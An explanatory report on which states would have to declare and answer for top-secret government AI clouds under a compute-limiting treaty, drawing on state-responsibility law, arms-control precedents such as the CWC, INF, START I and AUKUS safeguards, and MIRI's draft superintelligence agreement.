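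The United States is therefore not responsible for what AWS does merely because AWS is American. Nor would Australia be responsible for what the local subsidiary running its cloud does merely because that company is Australian. Even state ownership is usually not enough, and the American government does not own AWS. The commission cites a claim against Iran over property seized by a state-owned oil company. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure.

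A government's legal power over a company can make the company's conduct attributable to the state only if the government uses that power. If Corland ordered its company to carry out the forbidden run, the order would be Corland's act under Article 4, and the engineers' compliance would be attributable to Corland under Article 8.

A home state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. The usual standard is due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent harm by others. In 1923 gunmen in Greece killed members of an international commission marking the Greek-Albanian border. A panel of jurists advised that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglects to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue and punish the criminals. Iran was likewise responsible for failing to protect the American embassy, even before it adopted the students' conduct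 as its own.

A state can be responsible for failing to prevent a wrong it did not commit. The International Court of Justice held that Serbia had not committed the genocide of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica but had violated its duty to prevent it, as Morgan-Foster and Savoie explain in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (2007). According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), that duty comes from Article I of the Genocide Convention and is separate from the obligations in the articles that follow.

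An AI treaty could similarly require each party to take reasonable steps to stop its companies from supporting forbidden training runs anywhere in the world. Corland would then breach the treaty if its officials learned of Arvia's run and did nothing, although the run itself would remain Arvia's act.

Without such a clause, the case against Corland would be much weaker. General international law imposes some duties of this kind, but whether a state must police what its companies do abroad is far less settled. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania was responsible because it knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its waters and did not warn other states. That case concerned a state's own territory, so it is a better precedent against Belmark than against Corland.

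Even with a clause, the company may be unable to tell a forbidden training run from months of permitted work, and if it can't, Corland probably can't either. The treaty would determine what Corland should have done to find out, because the commission's articles set no general standard of care.

### The undeclared site

Now suppose that no state declared the data centre in Belmark, although it had twice as many chips as the treaty's threshold. The rules of attribution do very little to settle which state is in breach. Arvia, Belmark and Corland each have a ministry that could have declared it. Each ministry is an organ of its state under Article 4, so its failure to declare is attributable to that state. But the failure is a breach only if the state had a duty to declare, and the articles on state responsibility do not create one.

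The International Law Commission was explicit about this limit. Its articles deal with what it calls secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible and what follows from that. The duties themselves are primary rules, and states make them in treaties or through custom. The commission stresses that no breach can exist "in the abstract": one has to start from a particular obligation and see what it required of a particular state. A small change in the treaty's wording would therefore change the result:

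| Each party must declare large AI data centres... | State in breach if nobody declares the site |
|---|---|
| on its territory | Belmark |
| that its agencies use | Arvia |
| that companies based in it operate | Corland |

For the British and Australian clouds, the wording in the first two rows would put the duty on Britain and Australia respectively, because each is both the user state and the host state. The wording in the third row would put it on the United States. If the treaty referred only to each party's "own" computing, a court would have to interpret that word, because the rules of attribution could not settle its meaning.

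The negotiators could also change the rules of attribution. The commission's articles are mostly default rules, and Article 55 lets states agree on special ones, though they would need to do so in clear terms. In its case over Srebrenica, Bosnia argued that the nature of genocide justified assessing control over the whole campaign instead of each operation. The International Court of Justice refused to depart from the usual test without a clearly expressed special rule. A court is therefore unlikely to relax the test for AI merely because governments consider a training run very dangerous.

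A special rule could make the user state answer for every training run on its top-secret cloud, whoever ordered it. Inspectors would then need to prove only that the run took place, and Arvia could no longer blame the company's engineers. The home state could also guarantee its companies' compliance, and Corland would then answer for a run it had neither ordered nor known about.

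## How have arms treaties handled equipment that one state owns and another hosts or uses?

Governments faced the same problem earlier with weapons. When a state keeps weapons on an ally's land, or buys them from an ally and depends on it for maintenance, a treaty has to settle which of the two reports them. Two precedents, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, concern equipment on foreign soil. They fit the invented case in which Arvia's intelligence service uses a data centre in Belmark. In the other two, Britain's Trident missiles and the reactor fuel for Australia's planned submarines, an ally supplies equipment that the buyer uses itself. These are closer to the British and Australian contracts with AWS, except that the supplier is a government and not a company.

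The four cases came out differently:

| Case | Who declares | Who admits inspectors | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons on a foreign base | The owner in full, the host as far as it can | The owner, with the host's help | The owner, though the host has duties of its own |
| American missiles in Britain | The United States | The United States, with Britain's separate consent | The United States |
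| British Trident missiles | The United States reported transfers; Britain declared nothing | Nobody, for British submarines | The United States for its own duties; Britain had none |
| Fuel for Australian submarines | Australia, once the fuel is its responsibility | Australia, on terms still under negotiation | Australia |

### Chemical weapons: who owns them and where they are

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires each party to declare and destroy any it "owns or possesses", as well as any in a place under its "jurisdiction or control", whoever they belong to. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty, publishes the full text.

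An official American commentary, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, explains why the second half of this formula refers to places. The older Biological Weapons Convention applied "jurisdiction or control" to the weapons themselves. The chemical weapons negotiators could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed in another country by a company that the state partly owns. They avoided the question by referring to control of places, because international law is much clearer about that. A state has jurisdiction over its territory and over ships and aircraft on its register, and it controls its military bases and government facilities abroad.

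The case the negotiators could not settle closely resembles that of a cloud company. The American government owns no part of AWS, so its claim to "control" the company's machines abroad would be weaker than the claim that divided the negotiators. Under the formula they chose, a company's nationality does not affect who must declare.

Under Article III of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party must declare whether it has any chemical weapons or whether there are any in places under its jurisdiction or control. If so, it must give their precise location, the total quantity and a detailed inventory. It must also report any weapons on its territory that belong to another state and are on that state's base. These declarations are due within 30 days of the convention's entry into force for that party.

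The host may know little about what is on such a base, so it can omit details it cannot supply if it explains why. The American commentary stresses that this exception is narrow and applies only when another state both owns and possesses the weapons and they are in a place under another state's jurisdiction or control. If the owner is a party, it must supply the full inventory itself, which lets the OPCW compare its report with the host's.

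If an AI treaty copied these rules and replaced weapons with chips, Belmark would have to declare the data centre because it is on Belmark's territory. The exception would not apply, because the chips belong to a company rather than another state. Belmark would have to provide a full inventory of a site whose contents it might never have seen. Arvia would have to declare the site only if its service possessed the machines or controlled the place. The service would fairly clearly meet that test if Arvian officers guarded their own compound, but much less clearly if it only logged in to a hall that the company ran. Corland would have nothing to declare. Britain and Australia would each declare their own cloud.

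The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part I* defines a "plant site" as a local grouping of plants under one operational control. The Australian cloud will reportedly have three data centres. If they are far apart, an AI treaty with a similar definition would count them as separate sites, even if one operator ran all three.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives two states the same full duty in one situation. If a state abandoned chemical weapons on another party's territory without that party's consent, both must ensure the weapons are destroyed, and neither can use the other's inaction as an excuse. The state that abandoned them must provide the money and technical help, and the territorial state must cooperate. The rule would not carry over to a cloud, because the host has agreed to its presence, but it shows that negotiators can give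 two states a full duty and still decide in advance who pays.

### Inspecting a facility abroad

The convention distinguishes the state being inspected from the state where the inspection happens. A "Host State" is one whose territory contains facilities of another state that is a party. The "Inspected State Party" is usually the party on whose territory the inspectors work, but if the facility belongs to another party, the owner is the Inspected State Party.

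Under paragraph 19 of the general rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part II*, the inspected state exercises the rights and carries out the obligations, while the host must help the inspectors do their job in time. The OPCW must notify both states at the same time. Either state can reject a proposed inspector without giving a reason, but once it has been told of a particular inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team.

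The next two paragraphs cover cases in which only one of the two states has joined the treaty. If the data centre counted as Arvia's facility, the duties would be:

| Who has joined the treaty | Who must secure access |
|---|---|
| Arvia and Belmark | Arvia, with Belmark's help |
| Only Arvia | Arvia, which must also get Belmark to accept the inspectors |
| Only Belmark | Belmark, which must do what both states would otherwise have done |

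In the last two cases, the state must take "all necessary measures" to get the inspectors in, but it does not have to succeed. If it fails, it must show that it tried everything necessary. Belmark therefore cannot excuse itself just by pointing out that Arvia is not in the treaty. But Arvia could stay outside the treaty and refuse access, and Belmark would not be in breach if it could prove that it made a serious effort.

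None of these paragraphs gives a role to the home state of a company that runs the site. This rarely matters at a chemical plant, because the managers who can let inspectors in are on site and subject to local law. With a cloud, some of the relevant records could be at the company's headquarters in Corland, and these rules would give inspectors no right to ask Corland for them.

### How managed access protects secrets

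The convention lets inspectors choose what to inspect and interview staff. The state cannot search their papers, which have the same protection as a diplomat's. State officials can accompany the team, sit in on interviews and object to irrelevant questions. They can also examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival and exclude anything that is not on the approved list. Inspectors may not operate the facility themselves, so they ask the staff to run any process they need to see.

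The last rule would suit a top-secret cloud quite well, because an inspector could ask a cleared engineer to display the number of active chips and would not need to touch a keyboard. An intelligence agency would find it harder to accept the protection of inspectors' papers, since it could not check what a foreign official had written down before the official left.

The OPCW text provides "managed access" for the most sensitive sites during challenge inspections, in which one party demands an inspection of a site in another. The inspected state can propose a different boundary from the one requested, and the two sides negotiate it first. Inside the boundary, the state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, or limit inspectors to some of the buildings, which they pick at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides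 is unrelated to the suspected violation.

Chemical weapons inspectors can still do their work when machines are covered and computers are logged off, because the evidence they need is usually a chemical. They can take a sample near a covered machine and learn whether a banned agent is there without learning what else the machine does. At a data centre the computers are the evidence, so logging them off would remove much of what the inspectors came to check. Inspectors could still count racks, measure electricity use or choose halls at random, which might be enough to confirm the number of chips. But they would have no test as simple as a chemical sample to show whether a chip had been training a forbidden model or translating intercepted calls.

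The convention also has an easier task than an AI treaty would, because it aims to eliminate chemical weapons. A party that finds another state's weapons on its territory must make the "fullest efforts" to have them removed within a year of joining. An AI treaty would probably let states keep most of their chips and limit only how many they have or what they do with them, so a host would have to keep reporting a foreign agency's cloud for as long as it operated.

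### American missiles in Britain

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 8 December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of the American missiles or their support equipment were in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, none of which was a party to the treaty.

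Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States declared its bases in Britain, and Britain did not have to submit a list. According to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the treaty to the Senate, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, with site diagrams and photographs. They had to update the lists every six months and report each missile movement within 48 hours of its completion.

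Inspections were harder to arrange, because Washington could not let Soviet officers into British territory. It therefore negotiated a separate agreement with the five hosts, which they signed three days after the treaty (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, 1991). The hosts promised to allow the inspections and to help the United States carry out its obligations, but took on no other duties under the treaty. The United States "remains fully responsible" to the Soviet Union for its facilities on their territory.

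Britain also promised inspection rights directly to the Soviet Union, on condition that Soviet officials followed the treaty's inspection rules. The notes containing this promise, dated 21 December 1987 and reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1991), said that they did not affect the "exclusive obligations" of the United States and the Soviet Union to each other. If Britain had turned the inspectors away, it would have broken its own promise, but the United States would still have had to answer to Moscow under the treaty. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies, likewise exchanged notes with Washington to let American inspectors in.

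An inspection followed a tight schedule:

- The Soviet Union told the United States that a team was coming, and the United States immediately told the host.
- The host had 90 minutes to approve the flight after the United States informed it of the flight plan.
- The United States told the host which site the team would visit at least an hour before the team left the airport.
- The team had to reach the site within nine hours of naming it.
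- It could stay for 24 hours, or for up to eight hours more if the United States agreed.

The hosts kept some control over what happened on their territory. If an inspector had a criminal record in the host country or the United States, or either country had expelled them, the host could object and the United States then had to block that person. The hosts could nominate an escort, check the team's equipment together with the Americans, and hold at the airport anything unrelated to the inspection. The United States promised to get the hosts' consent before accepting any change to the inspection rules that directly affected them.

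The visits were limited to American facilities. A British minister told Parliament in December 1987 that only those at RAF Greenham Common and RAF Molesworth would be open to inspection, according to Hansard (1987), the official record of debates. The arrangement worked in practice. Soviet inspectors visited both bases on 28 May 1991, and by then the treaty had cost Britain less than £40,000 beyond normal defence spending, according to Hansard (1991).

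A similar agreement could work well for Arvia and Belmark. Arvia would declare the site and answer for it, while Belmark would admit the inspectors without becoming responsible for the training run. The main difference is that Arvia rents its machines from a company and might need the company's cooperation even to count them. The American government owned and operated the missiles, so it could describe and destroy them without asking anyone.

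The INF model fits the British cloud less neatly. In 1987 Britain provided the land, and the United States owned and used the equipment. With the cloud, Britain's own agencies use the service and an American company, AWS, supplies it. If negotiators copied the INF arrangement and made the United States responsible because of the supplier's nationality, Washington would have to answer for work it does not direct.

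The treaty also barred inspectors from missile factories, at American insistence, for reasons of national security. Instead, each side could permanently station inspectors at the gate of one of the other's plants, Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in Utah, to monitor what came out. Inspectors at the gate of a top-secret cloud's data center could likewise count the chips going in and out without going inside, but they would not learn what the chips were doing.

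After the Soviet Union broke up, some host states became parties to arms treaties. The Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports that six successor states had sites open to inspection. Four, including Russia and Ukraine, took an active part in carrying out the treaty. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which had one site each, agreed with the other parties to stay out of the inspections and meetings. A similarly limited role might suit a small country that hosts one foreign data centre.

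### Should an ally's weapons count?

Moscow at first insisted on counting British and French nuclear forces as though they belonged to the United States. *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes a Soviet proposal to limit each side to 300 medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft, with British and French forces included in the Western total.

The argument has some force, because a British missile aimed at the Soviet Union was as dangerous to it as an American one, and a limit on American missiles would have meant less if the allies could build more. But Washington regarded the British and French forces as independent and refused to bargain over them. The Soviet Union left the talks in November 1983, when the United States began deploying its new missiles in Europe, and returned in 1985. The final treaty did not count the British and French forces. It banned a whole class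 of American and Soviet missiles instead of setting a ceiling, so there was no Western total that could include the allies' weapons.

A treaty that limited each side's chips would raise the same question again. Suppose the limit is one million H100-equivalents, Corland has 960,000 at home, and its companies run another 60,000 for allied intelligence agencies. Corland is 40,000 below the limit if only the chips at home count, but 20,000 above it if the allied clouds count too. A rival would have reason to include them, especially if it suspected that the allies would share any models they trained. Corland could answer, as Washington did, that it does not command its allies' agencies and cannot bargain away their machines.

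The negotiators also had to deal with West Germany's Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States supplied the nuclear warheads. Late in the talks, the Soviet Union demanded that the treaty cover those warheads, while the United States insisted on excluding third countries' systems. West Germany ended the dispute in August 1987 by announcing that it would dismantle the missiles once the two superpowers had eliminated theirs. The United States then agreed to withdraw and eliminate the re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads, after its cooperation with West Germany on the missiles ended.

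The White House described the West German decision as a policy that did not legally bind the treaty's parties. The decision gave the Soviet Union much of what it wanted without making West Germany a party or admitting that the United States was responsible for an ally's missiles. Britain or Australia could similarly promise to keep a top-secret cloud below a certain size without joining an AI treaty. Other states would find that promise hard to enforce. It would also be harder to check than a missile's destruction, because a government can later enlarge a data centre.

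### British missiles from an American pool

Britain's nuclear submarines carry Trident II missiles drawn from a pool in the United States. This is probably the best-known case of one state relying on another's equipment for its own most secret and independent purposes. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) could have ended the arrangement, because in it the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to transfer long-range nuclear weapons to other states.

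An arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union made an exception for existing arrangements between allies. The treaty's first agreed statement, in the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *Agreed Statements*, says that the ban on transfers does not apply to "patterns of cooperation" that existed when the treaty was signed. The American government's commentary, FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, says both parties accepted that cooperation between the United States and Britain was the only such pattern. The United States had to notify the Soviet Union of transfers, so the missiles stayed on the record.

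American negotiators said that the United States would sell Britain the Trident II system, support it, and store and prepare Britain's undeployed missiles at King's Bay in Georgia. They said that the treaty would not apply to Britain's nuclear forces, and that Britain could put any combination of warheads on its missiles without changing the number of warheads the treaty attributed to American Tridents. The treaty counted warheads by type of missile, so a British test with more warheads could otherwise have raised the American total.

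The Soviet side wanted to know how the treaty would apply to missiles launched from American soil. In July 1990 the chief American negotiator said that any long-range ballistic missile launched from there would be treated as American and have to comply with the treaty. He said that a British missile launched from a British submarine was a matter for Britain alone, even if American radar tracked it. The Soviet negotiator said that his government was satisfied with these assurances.

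An AI treaty could make a similar exception for existing cooperation, which might cover both AWS contracts because they are already in place. Negotiators would have to decide whether the exception also covered new chips. A missile that Britain receives changes little in ten years, but a cloud contract may bring several generations of chips, each far more powerful than the last. Unless the treaty limited that growth, an exception for a modest system could eventually cover a very large one.

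The two states' roles are also harder to separate for a cloud than for a missile. Once a missile is aboard a British submarine, its location and the chain of command leave little doubt about who would launch it, but the same AWS engineers may keep maintaining a cloud throughout its life. START I also exempted cooperation between two governments, each of which could speak for its part of the arrangement, whereas the American government is not known to be a party to either cloud contract.

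START I handled foreign bases more simply, by barring the United States and the Soviet Union from permanently basing the weapons it covered outside their own territory. They could station heavy bombers abroad temporarily, but had to tell each other if the stay lasted more than 30 days or if more than 30 bombers were abroad at once. The treaty gave neither side the right to inspect the other's bombers there. If an AI treaty banned states from keeping large intelligence clouds abroad, Arvia would have to bring its computing home, but the ban would not affect the British or Australian cloud.

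### Nuclear safeguards and the moment when responsibility passes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to make sure that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), each of these states accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere".

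The last part of the formula is broader than the chemical weapons rule because it covers activities under a state's control as well as places. If an AI treaty used the same words, Arvia could not avoid its duties by arguing that Belmark controlled the building, because Arvia's service controlled the training run. But the run also took place on Belmark's territory, so both states would be covered. That helps if the aim is to leave no gaps, but it doesn't determine which state should report the site.

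The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, makes one state at a time responsible for nuclear material that crosses a border. The exporter is responsible until the importer takes over. The two states must agree on when that happens, which can be no later than when the material reaches its destination. A state does not become responsible merely because the material passes through its territory or travels on one of its ships.

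This rule would work well for shipments of chips. The exporting state could report that 10,000 chips had left, the importing state could report that 10,000 had arrived, and inspectors could investigate any difference. It works less well for rented computing, because nothing has to cross a border when Arvia's service starts using machines in Belmark. The parties would have to choose another event, such as the day the agency accepts the system from the company. Even then, responsibility might not pass completely, since the company would still be replacing parts and updating the software.

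The rule also depends on inspectors being able to measure the material. Uranium can change form but does not vanish, so inspectors can compare what a state received with what it has left. They can count chips in the same way, but computing time leaves no material to measure once it has been used. An inspector who arrives after a training run may find every chip in place and still not know that the run happened.

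### Fuel for Australia's submarines

Australia plans to buy eight nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its security partnership with Britain and the United States. The submarines will carry conventional weapons, but their reactors will use nuclear fuel from Australia's partners. Australia has no nuclear weapons and has to account for its nuclear material to the IAEA, while the three governments want to keep the reactor design secret. Of the four precedents, this is the closest to a top-secret cloud because a state uses sensitive foreign technology at home, and inspectors need some assurance about it without learning how it works.

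Article 14 of the model safeguards agreement lets a state use nuclear material for a permitted military purpose, such as submarine propulsion, without the usual safeguards, but only while the material is in that use. The state must first agree an arrangement with the IAEA, and it must keep the agency informed of the total amount and composition of the material. The IAEA's consent may not involve approving the military activity or receiving classified information about it. A similar clause in an AI treaty could require a state to report the number of chips at a secret site but not the workloads they run.

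By early December 2026, Australia and the IAEA were not known to have agreed on the arrangement, which Australia had asked to begin negotiating in March 2023 (IAEA, 2024). The agency's director general had issued a fourth report on the programme by March 2026 (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 10*, 2026). In June the two sides were still discussing how to define the area in which inspectors would account for the material and how to treat the new facilities (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). On 10 September a British diplomat told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the arrangement would come before the board once Australia and the agency had agreed on it (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026).

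Inspectors have not had to wait for the final arrangement, because Australia's ordinary safeguards agreements still apply. They have visited relevant locations in Australia and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. The three governments say the final arrangement will let the IAEA confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden others.

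China disputes the plan and has repeatedly put it on the IAEA board's agenda. Part of the dispute is over who should negotiate the terms. According to Mayhew, writing for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, opponents mainly want a special committee of the board to negotiate a model arrangement for all states without nuclear weapons. The AUKUS governments reply that the IAEA's statute authorises it to negotiate with each state directly and in confidence, and that the board will still see the result.

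Negotiating privately protects military secrets and allows terms that fit the particular submarine, but other states have to trust an agreement whose details they did not help to write. A common model would make it harder for a favoured country to get easier terms. States would face the same choice with top-secret clouds, and Britain and Australia would probably prefer private terms.

Australia will be responsible for the fuel after taking it over, and will admit the inspectors. Under a naval propulsion agreement that entered into force in January 2025, Britain and the United States can transfer nuclear material and equipment only after Australia has an Article 14 arrangement in place, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna. The mission also says the fuel will arrive in complete, welded power units. Nobody could use the fuel in a weapon without further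 chemical processing. Australia does not have the facilities for that and has promised not to acquire them.

A welded reactor unit is much easier to account for than a data centre. Inspectors can record the unit when it arrives and check it again when it leaves the submarine. The period of secret use in between matters less because the fuel is of little use for weapons while it stays sealed. With AI chips, the forbidden activity would take place during the period of secret use. Sealing the machines would not help, since they can train a model while sealed.

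Australia cannot receive its fuel until it has settled the terms with the IAEA, so all three governments have a strong reason to finish the negotiations. No such condition is known to apply to either top-secret cloud. If a treaty left the terms of inspection for later, the agencies could keep using their machines however long the talks took.

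## Who would have to declare these clouds under the AI agreements drafted so far?

No government has adopted a treaty that limits AI computing, but researchers have drafted several. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They admit that the political will for it does not exist and call their numbers best guesses, but the clauses are specific enough to apply to a top-secret cloud.

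### What a party would have to report

Article V requires each party to make sure that every "covered chip cluster" within its jurisdiction is in a facility it has declared to the coalition's technical body. A cluster is covered if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents. Within 120 days after the agreement enters into force, each party must submit a register of its clusters that gives the location, type and number of chips, with serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

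This threshold is very low for a government. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, roughly 0.04% of the US$1.3 billion that Australia has announced for its cloud. With a threshold of 16 instead of 5,000, the Australian and British clouds would almost certainly each be big enough to declare if they had any serious AI hardware.

Article IV deals with training runs, and its rules depend on their size:

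| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The party reports it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, if it further trains a model that existed before the agreement | Banned |

The last rule may affect intelligence agencies most. They are more likely to adapt an existing model to their own data than to build one from scratch, and the draft counts this fine-tuning as training.

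An agency would find the report hard to accept because it must include all the training code and data. For a signals intelligence agency, the data could be intercepted messages. Inspectors may review the material on site under supervision and may not take storage devices away. But the technical body can ask for copies of the model, and Article X requires it to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. An Australian agency that reported a training run could therefore reveal a good deal about its work to China.

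Agencies could do a lot of fine-tuning without reaching the reporting threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or fragment of text. An agency could therefore fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion tokens before it used 10^22 FLOP. That would be enough for many specialised jobs, such as teaching a model the vocabulary of a particular military.

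### A thousand chips in Australia

Suppose that the Australian cloud contains 1,000 H100-equivalents and that ASD trains a model on all of them at 50% of their peak. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the cluster performs:

1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations per second

At that rate it reaches 10^22 FLOP in about 5.6 hours, 10^23 (the limit for further training of an older model) in 2.3 days, and 10^24 in about 23 days. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would halve all three times. At the 2025 price, the chips would cost about $31 million.

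It is fairly clear that Australia must report the run. Article IV covers any run "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction", and ASD is part of the Australian government, so the obligation applies whatever "jurisdiction" means.

The United States might also have to report the training run. If AWS engineers set up the job and kept it running, other parties could argue that an entity within American jurisdiction had helped conduct it. The draft defines a training run but not what it means to conduct one. The argument would be weak if AWS had only supplied working machines.

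The register of chips is more of a problem, because Article V does not mention the party's own agencies. It refers only to clusters within a party's jurisdiction, and the draft's list of 20 definitions does not include that word. There are at least three ways to read it:

- If jurisdiction means territory, Australia declares the cluster because the machines are in Australia.
- If it means the nationality of the company, the United States declares it because AWS is American. But a local subsidiary will reportedly run the cloud, so this reading leads to the United States only if the parent company is the one that counts.
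- If it means control of the workload, Australia declares it because ASD decides what to run.

The first reading fits the draft best. Article V describes gathering chips into declared sites as a "domestic" process, in which inspectors accompany the local authorities. Article X requires a nation to let inspectors into a suspected site on its territory. But Article I requires parties to prevent the development of superintelligence within their "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction can extend beyond a state's borders. A government could therefore cite the draft to support a wider or narrower reading.

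### Two variants

Now suppose that ASD rents the same 1,000 chips in an AWS data centre in the United States. The United States would have to register the cluster under the first two readings, and Australia under the third. Australia would still have to report the training run, since its own agency conducts it. Under the first two readings, the United States would therefore list machines without necessarily knowing what ASD was doing with them, and Australia would have to describe a run in a building it could not open to inspectors.

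In the second variant, an American intelligence agency uses 1,000 chips in an AWS data centre in Australia. Under the territorial reading, Australia must declare the numbers and types of chips at the site, which the Americans may not want to share. The United States must report the run, and an American and a Chinese inspector must approve it. The American would be judging a secret project of their own government, and the Chinese inspector would be inside an American intelligence site in Australia. The draft does not provide for the Australian government's consent to the run.

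The reading of "jurisdiction" decides who registers the chips in each case:

| Case | Territory | Nationality of the company | Control of the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian agency, cloud in Australia | Australia | United States, or Australia if the subsidiary counts | Australia |
| Australian agency, cloud in the United States | United States | United States | Australia |
| American agency, cloud in Australia | Australia | United States, or Australia if the subsidiary counts | United States |

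The British cloud belongs in the first row, with Britain in place of Australia. It is the simplest case because the territorial and workload readings give the same answer.

### Declared once, twice or by nobody

If both governments adopt the same reading, one of them declares the cluster and the register is correct. If they adopt different readings, Australia might register the chips because they are on its soil while the United States registers them because an American company runs them, and the cluster would appear twice. Or Australia might treat the chips as American equipment while the United States treats them as Australian because of their location, and neither would list them.

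In both variants, each government could argue that the other should declare the cluster. When ASD uses a cloud in the United States, Washington could argue that the duty falls on the state whose agency controls the workload, and Canberra that it falls on the state where the cloud is located. When an American agency uses a cloud in Australia, the two governments could swap those arguments. Either government could leave a cluster off its register without lying, by choosing the reading that suited it.

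A thousand chips would make little difference to an American total in the millions. In a country with 20,000 other H100-equivalents, they would add 5%. The errors would grow if governments treated every American-run data centre in the same way, because American companies account for a large share of data centre investment abroad. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 4 million H100-equivalents at home and other countries have 2 million, half of them at American-run sites, and that no foreign company runs a site in the United States:

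| Rule that governments follow | United States | Other countries | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count by territory | 4 million | 2 million | 6 million |
| Count by the parent company's nationality | 5 million | 1 million | 6 million |
| Each uses the reading that adds to its own total | 5 million | 2 million | 7 million |
| Each uses the reading that reduces its own total | 4 million | 1 million | 5 million |

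The true total is 6 million, so one of the last two rows is a sixth too high and the other a sixth too low. The first two rows agree on the world total but put the American share at 67% and 83%. Negotiators would argue about that difference if a treaty set national limits, but the draft does not cap the number of chips a country may hold. It does let the coalition's Executive Council limit annual production.

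Double counting could also hide cheating. If two states both listed the Australian cluster and someone hid another 1,000 chips elsewhere, the declared worldwide total would still match the number of chips produced, and inspectors who compared only the totals would miss the hidden chips.

### How the draft could catch the errors

Serial numbers would solve much of this problem. The technical body could use them to remove one entry when the same chip appeared on two registers, and to look for chips that a factory had shipped but nobody had registered. But the draft requires serial numbers only "where available", and it would start tracking chips from the factory only after it took effect, so records for chips that AWS had installed earlier might be incomplete.

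*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would start with each state's own report, count the chips on site and install cameras to check that none were removed. This would verify how many chips a top-secret cloud holds, if the agency let the inspectors and their cameras in.

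If nobody registered the cluster, other states might not find it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. AWS would be a better source than a satellite, because the company must know roughly what it has installed. Under Article V, both the sending and the receiving state must help arrange any international transfer of chips. The technical body would therefore learn that the site existed from any new shipment from the United States to the Australian cloud.

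As another safeguard, a party that discovers a training run above the thresholds must report and halt it, regardless of who has jurisdiction. If AWS told the American government that ASD had started a large run, the United States would have to report its ally. But the clause covers only runs that a government discovers, so it gives governments a reason not to ask about them.

In the part of the draft that restricts AI research, Scher and colleagues describe a company in one jurisdiction whose employee, in a second, remotely operates chips in a third. To avoid gaps in such cases, Article VIII bars each party from funding, hosting, supervising or supplying chips for prohibited research. The duties to register chips and report runs have no similar list, although the same three states could be involved.

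### If Australia stays out

The examples so far assume that all the governments have joined. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies how such an agreement might end and assumes that China and NATO's members have signed. That group would include Britain but not Australia, though Finke expects the signatories to press other states to join.

Australia would then owe no declaration, whatever the treaty meant by jurisdiction. The American-run cloud in Australia would appear on a register only if the United States had to declare it because AWS is an American company. Under a territorial rule, the count would omit a cloud that served a close American ally and ran on an American company's machines, and China would probably object.

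Scher and colleagues would deal with outsiders mainly through a presumption against selling or transferring AI chips to states outside the agreement. If Australia stayed out, AWS would struggle to replace or expand the machines there. An Australian agency could still rent chips inside a member state, where inspectors would monitor them, though Scher and colleagues mention banning such remote access as a further option. Either way, Australia would have a strong reason to join.

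### An earlier draft that also bans use

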